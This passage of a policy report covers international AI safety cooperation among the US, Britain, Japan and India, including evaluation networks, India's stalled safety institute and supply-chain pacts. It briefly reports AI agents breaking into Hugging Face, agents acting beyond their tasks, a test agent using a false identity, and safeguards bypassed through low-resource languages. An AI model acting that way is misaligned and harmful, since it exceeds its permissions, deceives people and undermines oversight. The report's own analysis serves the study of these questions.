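NIST and the Japanese institute wrote "No differences noted" for 33 of the 39 topics. According to a footnote, they meant only that they found no major conceptual difference, so the two texts can still require very different amounts of work on the same topic. For example, they matched seven American items on risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation is willing to accept) with a single Japanese appendix entry and noted no difference.

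The crosswalks in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* list are also still the 2024 versions, although Japan's government revised its business guidelines in 2025 and again in March 2026. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other country's guidelines. Nobody has published figures on how many companies use the crosswalks.

### The US-Japan technology deal

Japan and the United States took up AI again on 28 October 2025, when Japan's science minister, Kimi Onoda, and Michael Kratsios of the White House signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) in Tokyo. It covers AI, telecoms, medicines, quantum computing, fusion and space. In *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the White House presented it as a way to "align regulatory and standards approaches" and speed up research.

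One of the eight points on AI concerns the Japanese and American institutes. The governments intend to advance and "refocus" their partnership towards "a shared mission to promote AI innovation". The institutes should work on best practice in measurement, help develop industry standards, and improve understanding of advanced models "to drive continued AI adoption". Another point is to make the two countries' guidelines more compatible, which would continue what the crosswalks began.

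The word "refocus" matters because the deal brought the partnership into line with the American institute, which had dropped "safety" from its name four months earlier. The AI section of the text uses the word "safety" only in the name of Japan's institute. It does not mention severe risks or shared tests, and it gives Japan no access to unreleased models.

Little in the clause is specific enough to check. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither government to any spending, and either can withdraw after giving notice. Japan's institute reports that it exchanged views with American counterparts in the year to March 2026, as it also did with Malta and Malaysia. The two institutes have not published a joint evaluation under the memorandum.

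The two countries have cooperated much more on research. On 4 June 2026 they announced that each would spend $500 million over five years on using AI in science, as part of the American Genesis Mission programme. Japan was the first country to join, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development* (2026). Japan's share is several times the one-off budget of its AI institute. The ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models came eight days later, and the technology deal contains nothing that Japan could have invoked against it.

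Japan's institute has also dealt directly with American companies. It signed its memorandum with Anthropic the day after the technology deal, and one with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes the OpenAI memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for cooperation on evaluations, benchmarks and cybersecurity, mainly by exchanging views and sharing what each side has learned. The announcement does not mention early access to models.

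### Britain and Japan

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, visited Tokyo in January 2026, and the two governments issued a statement on cybersecurity cooperation (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Japan-UK Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)*, 2026). He and Takaichi signed a broader agreement in London on 14 June, the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (UK Government, 2026). They declared that their countries would be "AI makers and not just AI takers". Two days earlier, the US government had shown what could happen to countries that rely on AI made elsewhere, although officials had presumably written most of the agreement by then.

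On AI, the two governments agreed to deepen cooperation between their institutes on the science of evaluation, start a high-level dialogue, promote the Hiroshima Process further, and help Japan host a summit after the 2027 one in Geneva. This agreement is not binding either. It includes the word "safe", which is absent from the AI section of the US-Japan deal, but the institutes are to cooperate through the Network, which both had already joined.

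Britain had offered Australia more direct cooperation three weeks earlier. The UK Government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* describes a memorandum under which the British and Australian institutes will work together to track frontier capabilities and share research findings. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and Japan does not, which may explain part of the difference. Japan's institute also has fewer findings to offer in return, since it does no pre-release testing.

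It is too early to say much about results. The Network completed its guide for evaluators in July, a month after the London agreement, but would almost certainly have done so without it. The agreement gives no date for the first high-level dialogue. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister and now has to carry out the agreement.

No British organisation has ever filed a report under the Hiroshima Process, although the British government supports it. Britain could make quick progress on one of its promises by persuading a few to file, which would take little more than a letter from a minister.

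### Foreign cooperation in Japan's law and plan

Japan's AI Act of 2025 mainly promotes AI. It directs the government to cooperate with other countries and help write international norms, and it requires a national plan, but it does not require foreign developers to share their models. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025. A draft of the second followed in June 2026, with more emphasis on working with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

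The final version of *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) assigns foreign cooperation to particular ministries. The communications ministry is to use the Hiroshima Process and its group of supporting countries to work with Southeast Asia and other developing regions. The economy ministry is to help write international technical standards. The Cabinet Office is to conduct "exchanges of views" on evaluation and standards with the American and British institutes, and to hold an AI summit in Japan "at an early date".

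Japan's government also wants its institute to evaluate highly capable frontier AI itself, with national security in mind, and to collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents across borders. These aims are much more ambitious than exchanging views. The institute will need more staff, which the government has promised in its plan, but it will also need the consent of foreign developers, which Tokyo can't guarantee. The government says it will keep reviewing its rules, including the AI Act, as frontier models become more capable, but it has not said that it will require developers to give the institute access.

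At the same time, Japan wants to rely less on its partners. The plan warns against "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and calls for more control over the computing power, data and models used in government, defence and critical infrastructure. This is compatible with seeking closer cooperation, because a country that has just lost access to a model overnight has good reason both to ask its ally for better terms and to prepare for a refusal. Japan also hopes to become harder to ignore by making itself more indispensable in semiconductors, equipment and materials.

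### Is Japan a bridge between regulatory systems?

People who follow AI policy often describe Japan as a bridge between the EU, which has binding rules, and the United States, which prefers voluntary ones. Japan has close ties to both, its own AI law imposes few requirements, and it started the one code of conduct that all G7 members support.

The work a company does for its Hiroshima report does not count under other systems, which limits the report's usefulness as a bridge between them. The OECD states that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them. A developer that has described its risk management to the OECD still has to satisfy California and the European Commission separately.

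The crosswalks come closer, because they can save a company work. But they connect two sets of voluntary guidelines that were already similar. The harder gap to close is between the EU's legal requirements and other countries' voluntary guidance, and the US-Japan crosswalks don't narrow it. Japan is not unusual in having crosswalks, since NIST also lists two with Singapore and one with South Korea. NIST had also compared its own framework with the draft EU law in January 2023, a year before Japan's institute existed.

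Japan did not visibly mediate in the disputes of 2026 either. When Washington restricted American models, Japan lost access like everyone else, and Britain regained its testing rights through its own lobbying.

The claim is stronger if it means that Japan brings together governments and companies that would otherwise work separately. OpenAI, Infosys, Fujitsu and the Paris transport operator have all answered a questionnaire that began as a Japanese initiative. The companies that made commitments in New Delhi are supposed to report their progress through the same channel. Japan has also sought partners beyond the G7, including through a separate AI initiative with India, and may soon host its own summit.

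For Hiroshima reports to help companies meet regulatory requirements, an authority with legal powers would have to accept them as part of a company's filing. The European Commission would be the most useful authority to persuade, because it can fine the developers. But it would need to know that the companies' answers were true, so the G7 would first have to pay somebody to check them.

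## Why is India outside the network, and which routes does it use instead?

India belongs to neither the Network nor the G7, so most technical cooperation on AI testing happens without it. The most likely reason it is outside the Network is that it had no AI safety institute when the ten members launched the group in November 2024. It announced one in January 2025 but had not formally established it by October 2026. India relies instead on summits, UN forums and separate agreements with the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the agreement with Japan covers model evaluation, and it does not appear to have led to a test yet.

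### The state of India's institute

In a memorandum of 8 January 2025 with IndiaAI, the government body that runs the national AI programme, Microsoft promised to help with an Indian safety institute (PIB, *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence’s potential*, 2025). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did not announce the institute until three weeks later.

Unlike Britain's AISI, the Indian institute is meant to do much of its work outside government. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, with universities, companies and research bodies as the spokes. Each partner sets up a "cell", and the hub gives it work that matches its expertise. To check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil, for example, the hub could ask a university with Tamil-speaking doctors to write the test and grade the answers.

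This design suits a country with many languages and with researchers spread over many campuses. It is less suitable for testing unreleased models, because a developer worried about leaks would have to trust every cell that handled the model. IndiaAI does not seem to have had such tests in mind, since it left them out of the institute's tasks when it invited partners to apply in May 2025. The tasks it listed were developing Indian tools and benchmarks, writing guidelines, training people, and preparing the country for "next-generation AI systems".

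So far the main result is a set of research projects. IndiaAI had selected eight by January 2025, and then asked for proposals on watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. In a speech in October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, said there were 13 projects and that the number would grow once the government had formally established the institute (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*).

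Official descriptions of the institute contradict one another. In its May 2025 call for partners, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". The government magazine New India Samachar (March 2026) described it as already working to build "safety, security, and trust". Yet the ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, online by late November, reported that an AI safety institute was "being considered".

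These accounts are consistent if officials use the same name for both a grant programme for researchers, which is already running, and a public body with a director, staff and formal authority, which does not seem to exist yet.

Shrivastava gave no reason for the delay. The search for a director began sixteen months after the announcement, which probably explains part of it. Officials may also want to decide what the institute should test for before they set it up. The regulatory framework they are drafting includes testing standards, but it is also late.

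### Why India is not a member of the Network

India had not joined the Seoul declaration from which the Network grew, and it had not yet announced an institute when the Network launched. Neither fact is an official explanation for India's absence. IndiaAI did not mention the Network in its 2025 announcement or its call for partners, and it is unclear whether India ever asked to join or was invited.

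India's lack of an institute can't fully explain its absence from the network. Some members take part through a government office, so India could presumably have sent its IT ministry. Members also don't need a large testing team, since Kenya's part in the second exercise was to grade answers in Kiswahili.

India may have seen little to gain from joining a group that studies advanced models, because its officials regard frontier models as other countries' business. It may also prefer forums where developing countries have more weight. In a 2026 statement on AI, the Indian and Japanese prime ministers named the G20, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN as places to coordinate. They left out the Network, although Japan belongs to it. India is still willing to join some small groups led by rich countries, as it did with the US-led Pax Silica in February 2026.

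Indian testers can still use what the Network publishes, including its July 2026 guide for evaluators. But they don't gain experience running the same test as other governments and finding out why the scores differ. India also has no say in which languages and risks the members test next.

### What the Indian government wants

Indian officials care about safety, but they put more emphasis on access to AI and its use in development. In September 2026, IT ministry sources responded to warnings of catastrophe from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and to worldwide calls for a pause, by saying that India had no reason to slow down. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes them as saying, "We are not at the frontier end of it." They said India aimed to build applications and models that work for its own people, not necessarily frontier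 models.

That is a good answer to whether Indian researchers should pause, since a halt to frontier training would hardly affect a start-up that builds an app for farmers. But Indians use frontier models that American companies build, so it doesn't show that they are safe.

India already requires organisations to report cyber incidents to the authorities, and the sources said that this covers AI agents that act beyond their intended tasks. The ministry was tightening the rules on how quickly organisations must report and what they must include. Unlike early access to a model, this reporting duty doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill or the US government's permission, but officials learn about a fault only after something has gone wrong.

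India's main complaint about international AI rules is over who writes them. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that the two leading countries should not make the rules alone, and asked for India and others to be included in the consultation. He also cited Anthropic's Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation.

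India has regulated AI lightly at home, with no general AI law. It relies mostly on the Information Technology Act of 2000. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 contain seven principles, called *sutras*, and recommendations in six areas, according to Mint's *AI governance*.

Following the guidelines, the IT ministry set up a group of ministers and senior officials to coordinate AI policy, and a committee of experts to advise it. The committee includes academics from two Indian Institutes of Technology and representatives of industry bodies. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists the committee's tasks, which include assessing emerging capabilities and finding gaps in regulation. The committee can warn ministers that a capability looks dangerous, but without a testing institute it has to rely largely on what developers and foreign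 governments publish.

India's light approach is now changing. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reported that on 8 October Vaishnaw promised a draft consultation paper within 30 days, though he expected industry to carry out "a bulk of these regulations". Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law. The government had said only months earlier that it did not need one covering all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

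The consultation paper had still not appeared in early December. A ministry official told Hindustan Times that it was nearly ready but that new developments kept forcing changes (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). The latest were advanced models and AI-assisted research on breaking encryption. The official expected the framework to set general principles and leave the details to each sector's regulators.

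Legal experts disagree about this division of labour. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India's approach to regulating technology was cautious and "much delayed", and that the country needed a robust AI law soon. Kazim Rizvi of The Dialogue, a think tank, thought India was right to take its time because sector regulators were already acting. He cited the securities regulator, which now makes investment advisers tell clients how far they use AI. Such rules can protect investors from careless advisers, but they are much less useful against a model that helps criminals attack banks, because a securities regulator has no way to find out whether the model can do that.

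### Critics who want a working institute

Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, a policy initiative, argued in the Hindustan Times that no Indian body works solely on testing the models that reach Indian users. He wrote that officials and executives constantly ask whether a model is safe from an Indian point of view and works in Indian languages, but that nobody independent can tell them.

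He also argued that the company selling an AI system to India's armed forces should not be the only one to vet it. The forces are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting. India has a place in most of the forums where governments discuss AI standards, but Chaudhuri warned that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". For example, if an Indian delegate says that a proposed safeguard fails in Hindi, other governments will want to see the test results.

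Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Chaudhuri reported that work on Indian benchmarks was under way, but argued that they would be of limited use without an institution to run them.

The government replies that work has begun and more will follow. Shrivastava pointed to the 13 projects, and the ministry is planning testing standards. These steps show that officials accept much of the criticism. The disagreement is mainly about urgency, and on that the critics have the better case. A research grant for a deepfake detector may be worthwhile, but it does not help a hospital in Chennai judge whether the latest American model is safe to use.

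### Agreements with the United States, Britain and Japan

| Partner | Main agreements | Model evaluation | AI results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TRUST (2025); AI Opportunity Partnership (2026) | Not among the reported aims | Mostly statements of intent |
| Britain | Technology Security Initiative (2024) | Not among the stated AI aims | A joint AI centre, several projects and four company pilots |
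| Japan | Japan-India AI Cooperation Initiative (2025) | Included | One strategic dialogue; memoranda on building models |

India and the United States began a technology partnership called iCET in January 2023 and relaunched it in February 2025 as TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"). The two leaders came closest to addressing AI safety when they promised, in a statement quoted in The Arunachal Times, to encourage "verified technology vendors" and protect sensitive technologies. These promises cover equipment suppliers and theft, but not how AI models behave.

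The leaders also promised a roadmap on AI infrastructure by the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the roadmap's three goals: speeding up the construction of American AI infrastructure in India, removing obstacles to financing and powering it, and supporting new models and applications. It is unclear whether the governments finished the roadmap. Amar Ujala's *क्या है ट्रस्ट* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the American ambassador was promoting TRUST as a way to protect undersea cables.

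In February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, India and the United States signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership as an addition to the Pax Silica declaration. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that they rejected the "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems, strengthen supply chains for chips and energy, and encourage private innovation. India's foreign ministry emphasised supply chains, critical minerals and "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). None of these aims requires either government to test AI models.

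The promise to align regulation could eventually affect safety, but the two governments justified it as a way to promote growth, so it may well lead to fewer rules. The partnership also gave India no visible protection when the US government restricted American models less than four months after the signing. The June directive barred all foreigners, including Indians, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The UK-India Technology Security Initiative dates from July 2024. The two countries' national security advisers coordinate it, and its seven fields include AI, telecoms, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme*.

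The British and Indian governments have mostly described their AI work as responsible or trustworthy rather than making commitments on safety. In their first anniversary statement, *UK-India Technology Security Initiative*, they said they had accelerated "responsible and trustworthy AI", citing a conference on AI opportunities in Bengaluru. They also planned a joint AI centre to promote "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption". By October 2025 they had established the centre, according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office, which lists its fields as health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology.

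Narayan told the UK Parliament in April 2026 that the centre had delivered several joint innovation projects, according to ETV Bharat's *India-UK Tech Partnership Will Secure Supply Chains, UK Parliament Told* (2026). Britain and India have disclosed more about their telecoms centre, which started with £24 million of joint funding and also works on AI in phone networks.

In December Narayan visited India and announced four trials of British AI products at Indian companies. In one, which involves something like an evaluation, Disseqt AI will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, on new ways of "stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents", according to the British Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms*. If CRED used an agent to handle refunds, for example, Disseqt could try to trick it into paying the wrong person.

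This trial could make CRED's customers safer, but it tests a commercial product at a single company. Neither government has promised to publish the results. AISI has no visible part in it, which is a missed opportunity because Britain coordinates the Network and agreed in 2026 to cooperate more closely with the Australian and Canadian institutes. A similar agreement with India would be harder while the Indian institute does not formally exist.

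India's agreements with Japan go furthest on evaluation. In the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, issued by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2026, Prime Ministers Narendra Modi and Sanae Takaichi built on the previous year's initiative and called for closer cooperation on "AI model evaluation, capability assessment", and on shared guidance and testing tools. They suggested that Indian and Japanese bodies use the New Delhi summit's Trusted AI Commons for this work.

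Modi and Takaichi also addressed restricted models such as Mythos, writing that rules on evaluation, release and access should be "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". They presumably count both their countries among those partners. Neither government controls access to a leading frontier model, so this was in effect a joint request to the US government and the American developers.

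The results are thinner than the text. Officials held a first AI Strategic Dialogue in April 2026, and Japan co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which wrote a guidance note on governance. The prime ministers also welcomed three memoranda:

- IIT Bombay, the Indian developer BharatGen and Japan's National Institute of Informatics would develop language models together.
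- The AI companies Sarvam of India and Preferred Networks of Japan would cooperate on AI technology from top to bottom.
- IndiaAI and Japan's economy ministry would support AI developers from both countries.

The published statement still has "[P]" beside each memorandum, which diplomats often use to mark provisional wording, so it is uncertain whether all three had been signed. All three concern building AI, and none is specifically about testing it. The prime ministers did not name either country's AI safety institute, so no particular body has to carry out the promise on evaluation.

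### What India could bring to shared testing

The Network could use India's help with testing in Indian languages. When its members tested safeguards in ten languages, an AI judge disagreed with human graders on 15.0% of the Telugu answers. A tester relying on the AI judge alone would not know which answers those were. India could supply human graders for Telugu and Hindi, and for languages such as Tamil, Bengali and Marathi, which the Network's published safeguard tests have not covered.

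Other countries would benefit too. Anybody with translation software can put a dangerous request into Telugu, so people in Tokyo or London can also get past a safeguard that fails in Telugu.

India could also make the tests larger. In the Network's exercise on agents, the better of two models passed 46% of the tasks on average, and each language had 156 tasks. At that pass rate, the standard error for one language is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between Hindi and English could easily be due to chance. To halve the error, testers would need four times as many tasks, which means adding 468 in each language.

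Indian universities would be well placed to write these tasks and base them on Indian life. One agent in the exercise used a false identity to apply for an American Social Security number. An Indian version could use Aadhaar, the national identity number, and the kind of scam that Indian banks see.

Computing power should not be an obstacle. The IndiaAI Mission's shared pool has grown to over 45,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to a lawyer quoted by NDTV, and the government plans to acquire another 3,000 for its own use. Testing an open-weight model does not require the developer's permission. The main thing India lacks is a permanent team to choose the tests, keep the settings the same at every university and publish the results.

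Such a team could start by turning the companies' vague promise to test models in more languages into a specific test. Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race* describes that promise, one of the two New Delhi commitments it covers. If India published a safety benchmark in Hindi and Telugu before the Geneva summit in June 2027, outsiders could use it to check how safe the companies' models are in those languages.

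## Do the supply-chain and security pacts make frontier AI safer?

The pacts can make frontier AI safer only indirectly. All four governments belong to Pax Silica, the US-led coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, and signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. They promised to guard chips, software, ports and power supplies together, but no signatory promised to test models. The Five Eyes, the Quad and the countries behind the Kyoto Vision all issued statements on AI in 2026, and none of them promised testing either. The pacts may still help, because a stolen model is more dangerous than a guarded one, and a well-defended network suffers less from attacks that use AI.

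### Three aims behind one word

Officials use "security" and "trusted" for at least three different aims:

- **Keeping technology from adversaries.** Governments stop a rival state from buying, copying or stealing chips, designs or trained models.
- **Protecting systems from attack.** Companies and agencies keep hackers and saboteurs out of data centres, banks and power grids.
- **Preventing harm by the models themselves.** Testers find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or act against its users' wishes, and the developer fixes it or holds it back.

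A developer can achieve the first two without achieving the third. Suppose a company trains a model on closely guarded chips, in a data centre that has never been hacked, and sells it only in allied countries. If a customer in Osaka can get the model to design a virus, none of that protection helps. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI test for this kind of danger.

The aims of security and safety do overlap. Someone who steals a model's trained parameters can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, so preventing theft also keeps the safeguards in place. *Distilling*, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers, raises a similar problem because a company can copy a model's skills this way without copying its refusals. In September 2026 American agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*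 (2026).

| Text | US | Britain | Japan | India | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since February 2026 | Keeping technology from adversaries |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Protecting systems from attack |
| Kyoto Vision, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Faster science (none of the three) |
| Quad pledge, October 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Access to AI from trusted suppliers |
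| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The first two aims together |

### Pax Silica before San Francisco

Japan, Britain, Israel, Australia, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The declaration encourages joint work on every layer of the AI industry, from mineral refining to "frontier foundation models". It also stresses cooperation in enforcing each country's rules against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technologies, which serves the first aim.

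The signatories gave the third aim half a sentence at most. They called "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity, but they did not define the term or propose a way to tell whether a model is trustworthy.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the Pax Silica coalition, told the Financial Times that no existing group was built to manage the AI economy. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) reports that he also presented the coalition as an alternative to UN initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the coalition's purpose as competing with China on the supply chains that make AI possible.

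Access to AI technology was a large part of the attraction for India, which joined Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit. The founding members had promised to "endeavor" to give trusted partners the "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to applications. The Carnegie Endowment observed in March 2026 that this promise carried no licensing requirements "yet". Helberg said at India's signing that the members were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

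The June ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models also shut out the citizens of every partner country, even though the partners had signed up to protect American technology. Asked about the partners' exclusion, a State Department representative replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

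The reply came during the coalition's second summit, where 35 economies signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a wider counterpart to the one India and the United States had signed in February. The signatories want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and others can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The word "test" appears only once in the statement and seems to mean trying out products. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

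### What the four governments signed in November

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific than the first one. Australia, Israel, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it along with the four governments, and the signatories defined two things they would protect together. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text.

*Sensitive technologies* are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. The signatories worry about "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors", so protecting these technologies serves the first aim. *Critical infrastructure* covers the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms those supply chains depend on. The dangers to it include disruption, hostile control and exposure of data, so this half of the declaration serves the second aim.

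The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department listed five proposals:

1. policy frameworks that favour innovation
2. the use of AI in key sectors
3. supply-chain cooperation, from raw materials to finished systems
4. safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
5. AI security and resilience

The fifth working group sounds the most likely to take on safety work. VOA's *미한 등 10개국, 'AI 공급망 보호' 선언…5개 분야 실무그룹 추진* describes the group's subject as protecting AI technology and infrastructure, and restoring them after something goes wrong. That would cover a power cut at a data centre but not a model that deceives its testers, unless officials interpreted "protecting" very broadly.

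The announcement did not say which countries would join which group or when the groups would first meet. Participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. Sharaf, an Emirati minister, also discussed "end-to-end security" for AI models with the president of the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, so they were probably discussing how to protect models from attack rather than how to prevent attacks by models.

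The declaration leaves some room for testing frontier models. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously endanger the signatories' security, and a criminal who uses a frontier model to rob a bank is misusing it. On that reading, the fifth group could study how easily people get past models' safeguards, which is a large part of AISI's work. But the phrase would not obviously cover a model that causes harm when nobody has misused it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The definition also covers only what governments should guard, and doesn't require them to examine anything.

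The published remit covers chips, data centres and know-how, and the members would have to agree to add model testing. Accounts from the signatories suggest a focus on protecting technology instead. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* calls preventing the leakage of sensitive knowledge a central objective. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that the members would draw up a joint list of technologies needing protection from Chinese influence. The scope Mint describes includes chip design, rare earths and energy, but not the models.

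### The Five Eyes, without Japan and India

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop, in *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, took this to mean that the public would have such hacking abilities within the year, even if AI companies tried to withhold them. The agencies cited no secret evidence for their forecast.

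They advised exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting who can log in, and rehearsing for a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. All of it serves the second aim, and they did not ask AI developers to do anything about testing.

Repairing software flaws faster still helps against cyberattacks that use AI models. If a bank repairs a flaw within a day instead of a month, a model that can exploit the flaw becomes less dangerous, whoever made the model and however weak its safeguards are. This approach helps much less against biological attacks, because the closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes far longer.

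The agencies also urged organisations to use AI for their own defence. The American ban on foreign use of Anthropic's strongest models was still in force at the time, so British and Australian companies that wanted to follow the advice had to use weaker models.

Japanese and Indian companies can follow the public advice as well as anyone, but their governments are not in the partnership behind it, through which the five countries share information on threats. That information may matter more than the public advice, since a warning about a particular flaw helps a defender more than a reminder to install updates.

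### The Quad's $85 million

The Quad is a partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Its foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 31 October 2026 and announced more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to "trusted AI" across the Indo-Pacific, partly through a new Quad accelerator. The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*, published the next day, noted that the ministers had not said how much each country would pay or how they would divide the money.

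The ministers did not explain "trusted" either, but they used the same word for 5G projects and undersea cables. A cable has no behaviour to evaluate, so a trusted cable is presumably one from a supplier that the four governments don't regard as hostile. If "trusted AI" means the same, a model could qualify because of where it comes from, without anyone checking what it does. The ministers also plan to look for weak points in the supply of semiconductors and AI hardware before those weaknesses cause disruptions.

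The sum is more than seven times the American institute's annual budget. A tenth of it could pay for serious tests of the models that the Quad wants its neighbours to adopt, including tests in their languages, but the ministers announced no such tests.

### The Kyoto Vision

In early October the United States and 16 other countries, including Britain and Japan but not India, endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). The signatories pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing power, and backed new ways of funding science and training young scientists. *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026) called the one-page text sensible but "rather innocuous", since it commits nobody to anything specific.

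The agreement is relevant to safety in one respect. The White House said that the signatories saw an opportunity for "autonomous experimentation at scale", in which AI systems run experiments themselves. Such a laboratory could find a new antibiotic, but without good controls it could also make something dangerous. Neither IANS nor Curry mentions any provision for such controls.

### Can these pacts carry safety work?

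The argument that these pacts can make frontier AI safer starts with their political weight, which is much greater than that of the institutes that test models. Foreign ministers attend Quad meetings, an under secretary of state runs Pax Silica, and intelligence agencies staff the Five Eyes. An official who wants money for testing may be more likely to get it by presenting testing as a security measure.

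Two precedents are the National Security Agency's help with the o1 tests and the British and Canadian plan to share sensitive findings through the Five Eyes. Pax Silica also includes all four governments, unlike the Network, the G7 and the Quad. If the fifth working group took up model security seriously, officials from all four countries could discuss it there regularly.

But attention hasn't yet produced much, even on supply chains. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but found "few tangible outcomes" beyond the June statement. The projects Bean describes include a curriculum developed with Stanford University, a scheme to modernise ports and customs, starting in Panama, and a planned industrial park in the Philippines. None involves testing a model. The coalition is struggling to deliver its supply-chain work, so it probably won't take on model testing,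 which is the job of other bodies.

Critics can also argue that the pacts displace safety work. Officials have limited time, and a government that has signed several documents about "secure and trusted AI" can say that it has dealt with the subject. The first of the five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, might discourage members from regulating developers. But the dates don't support the stronger claim that Pax Silica caused the decline in safety work, most of which came earlier. Governments had already dropped severe risks from their summit declaration in February 2025, and the Network published its last testing exercise that July, five months before Pax Silica began.

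Rivalry with China is the more serious objection. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but the day it was signed, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The next day Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

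So far the visible damage is small. China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration two months after Pax Silica began, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety and incidents. Mao would not say whether Xi would raise the new declaration with Trump. The American position has not been absolute either. In the week after Pax Silica's launch, Helberg defended the administration's policy on chip exports to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

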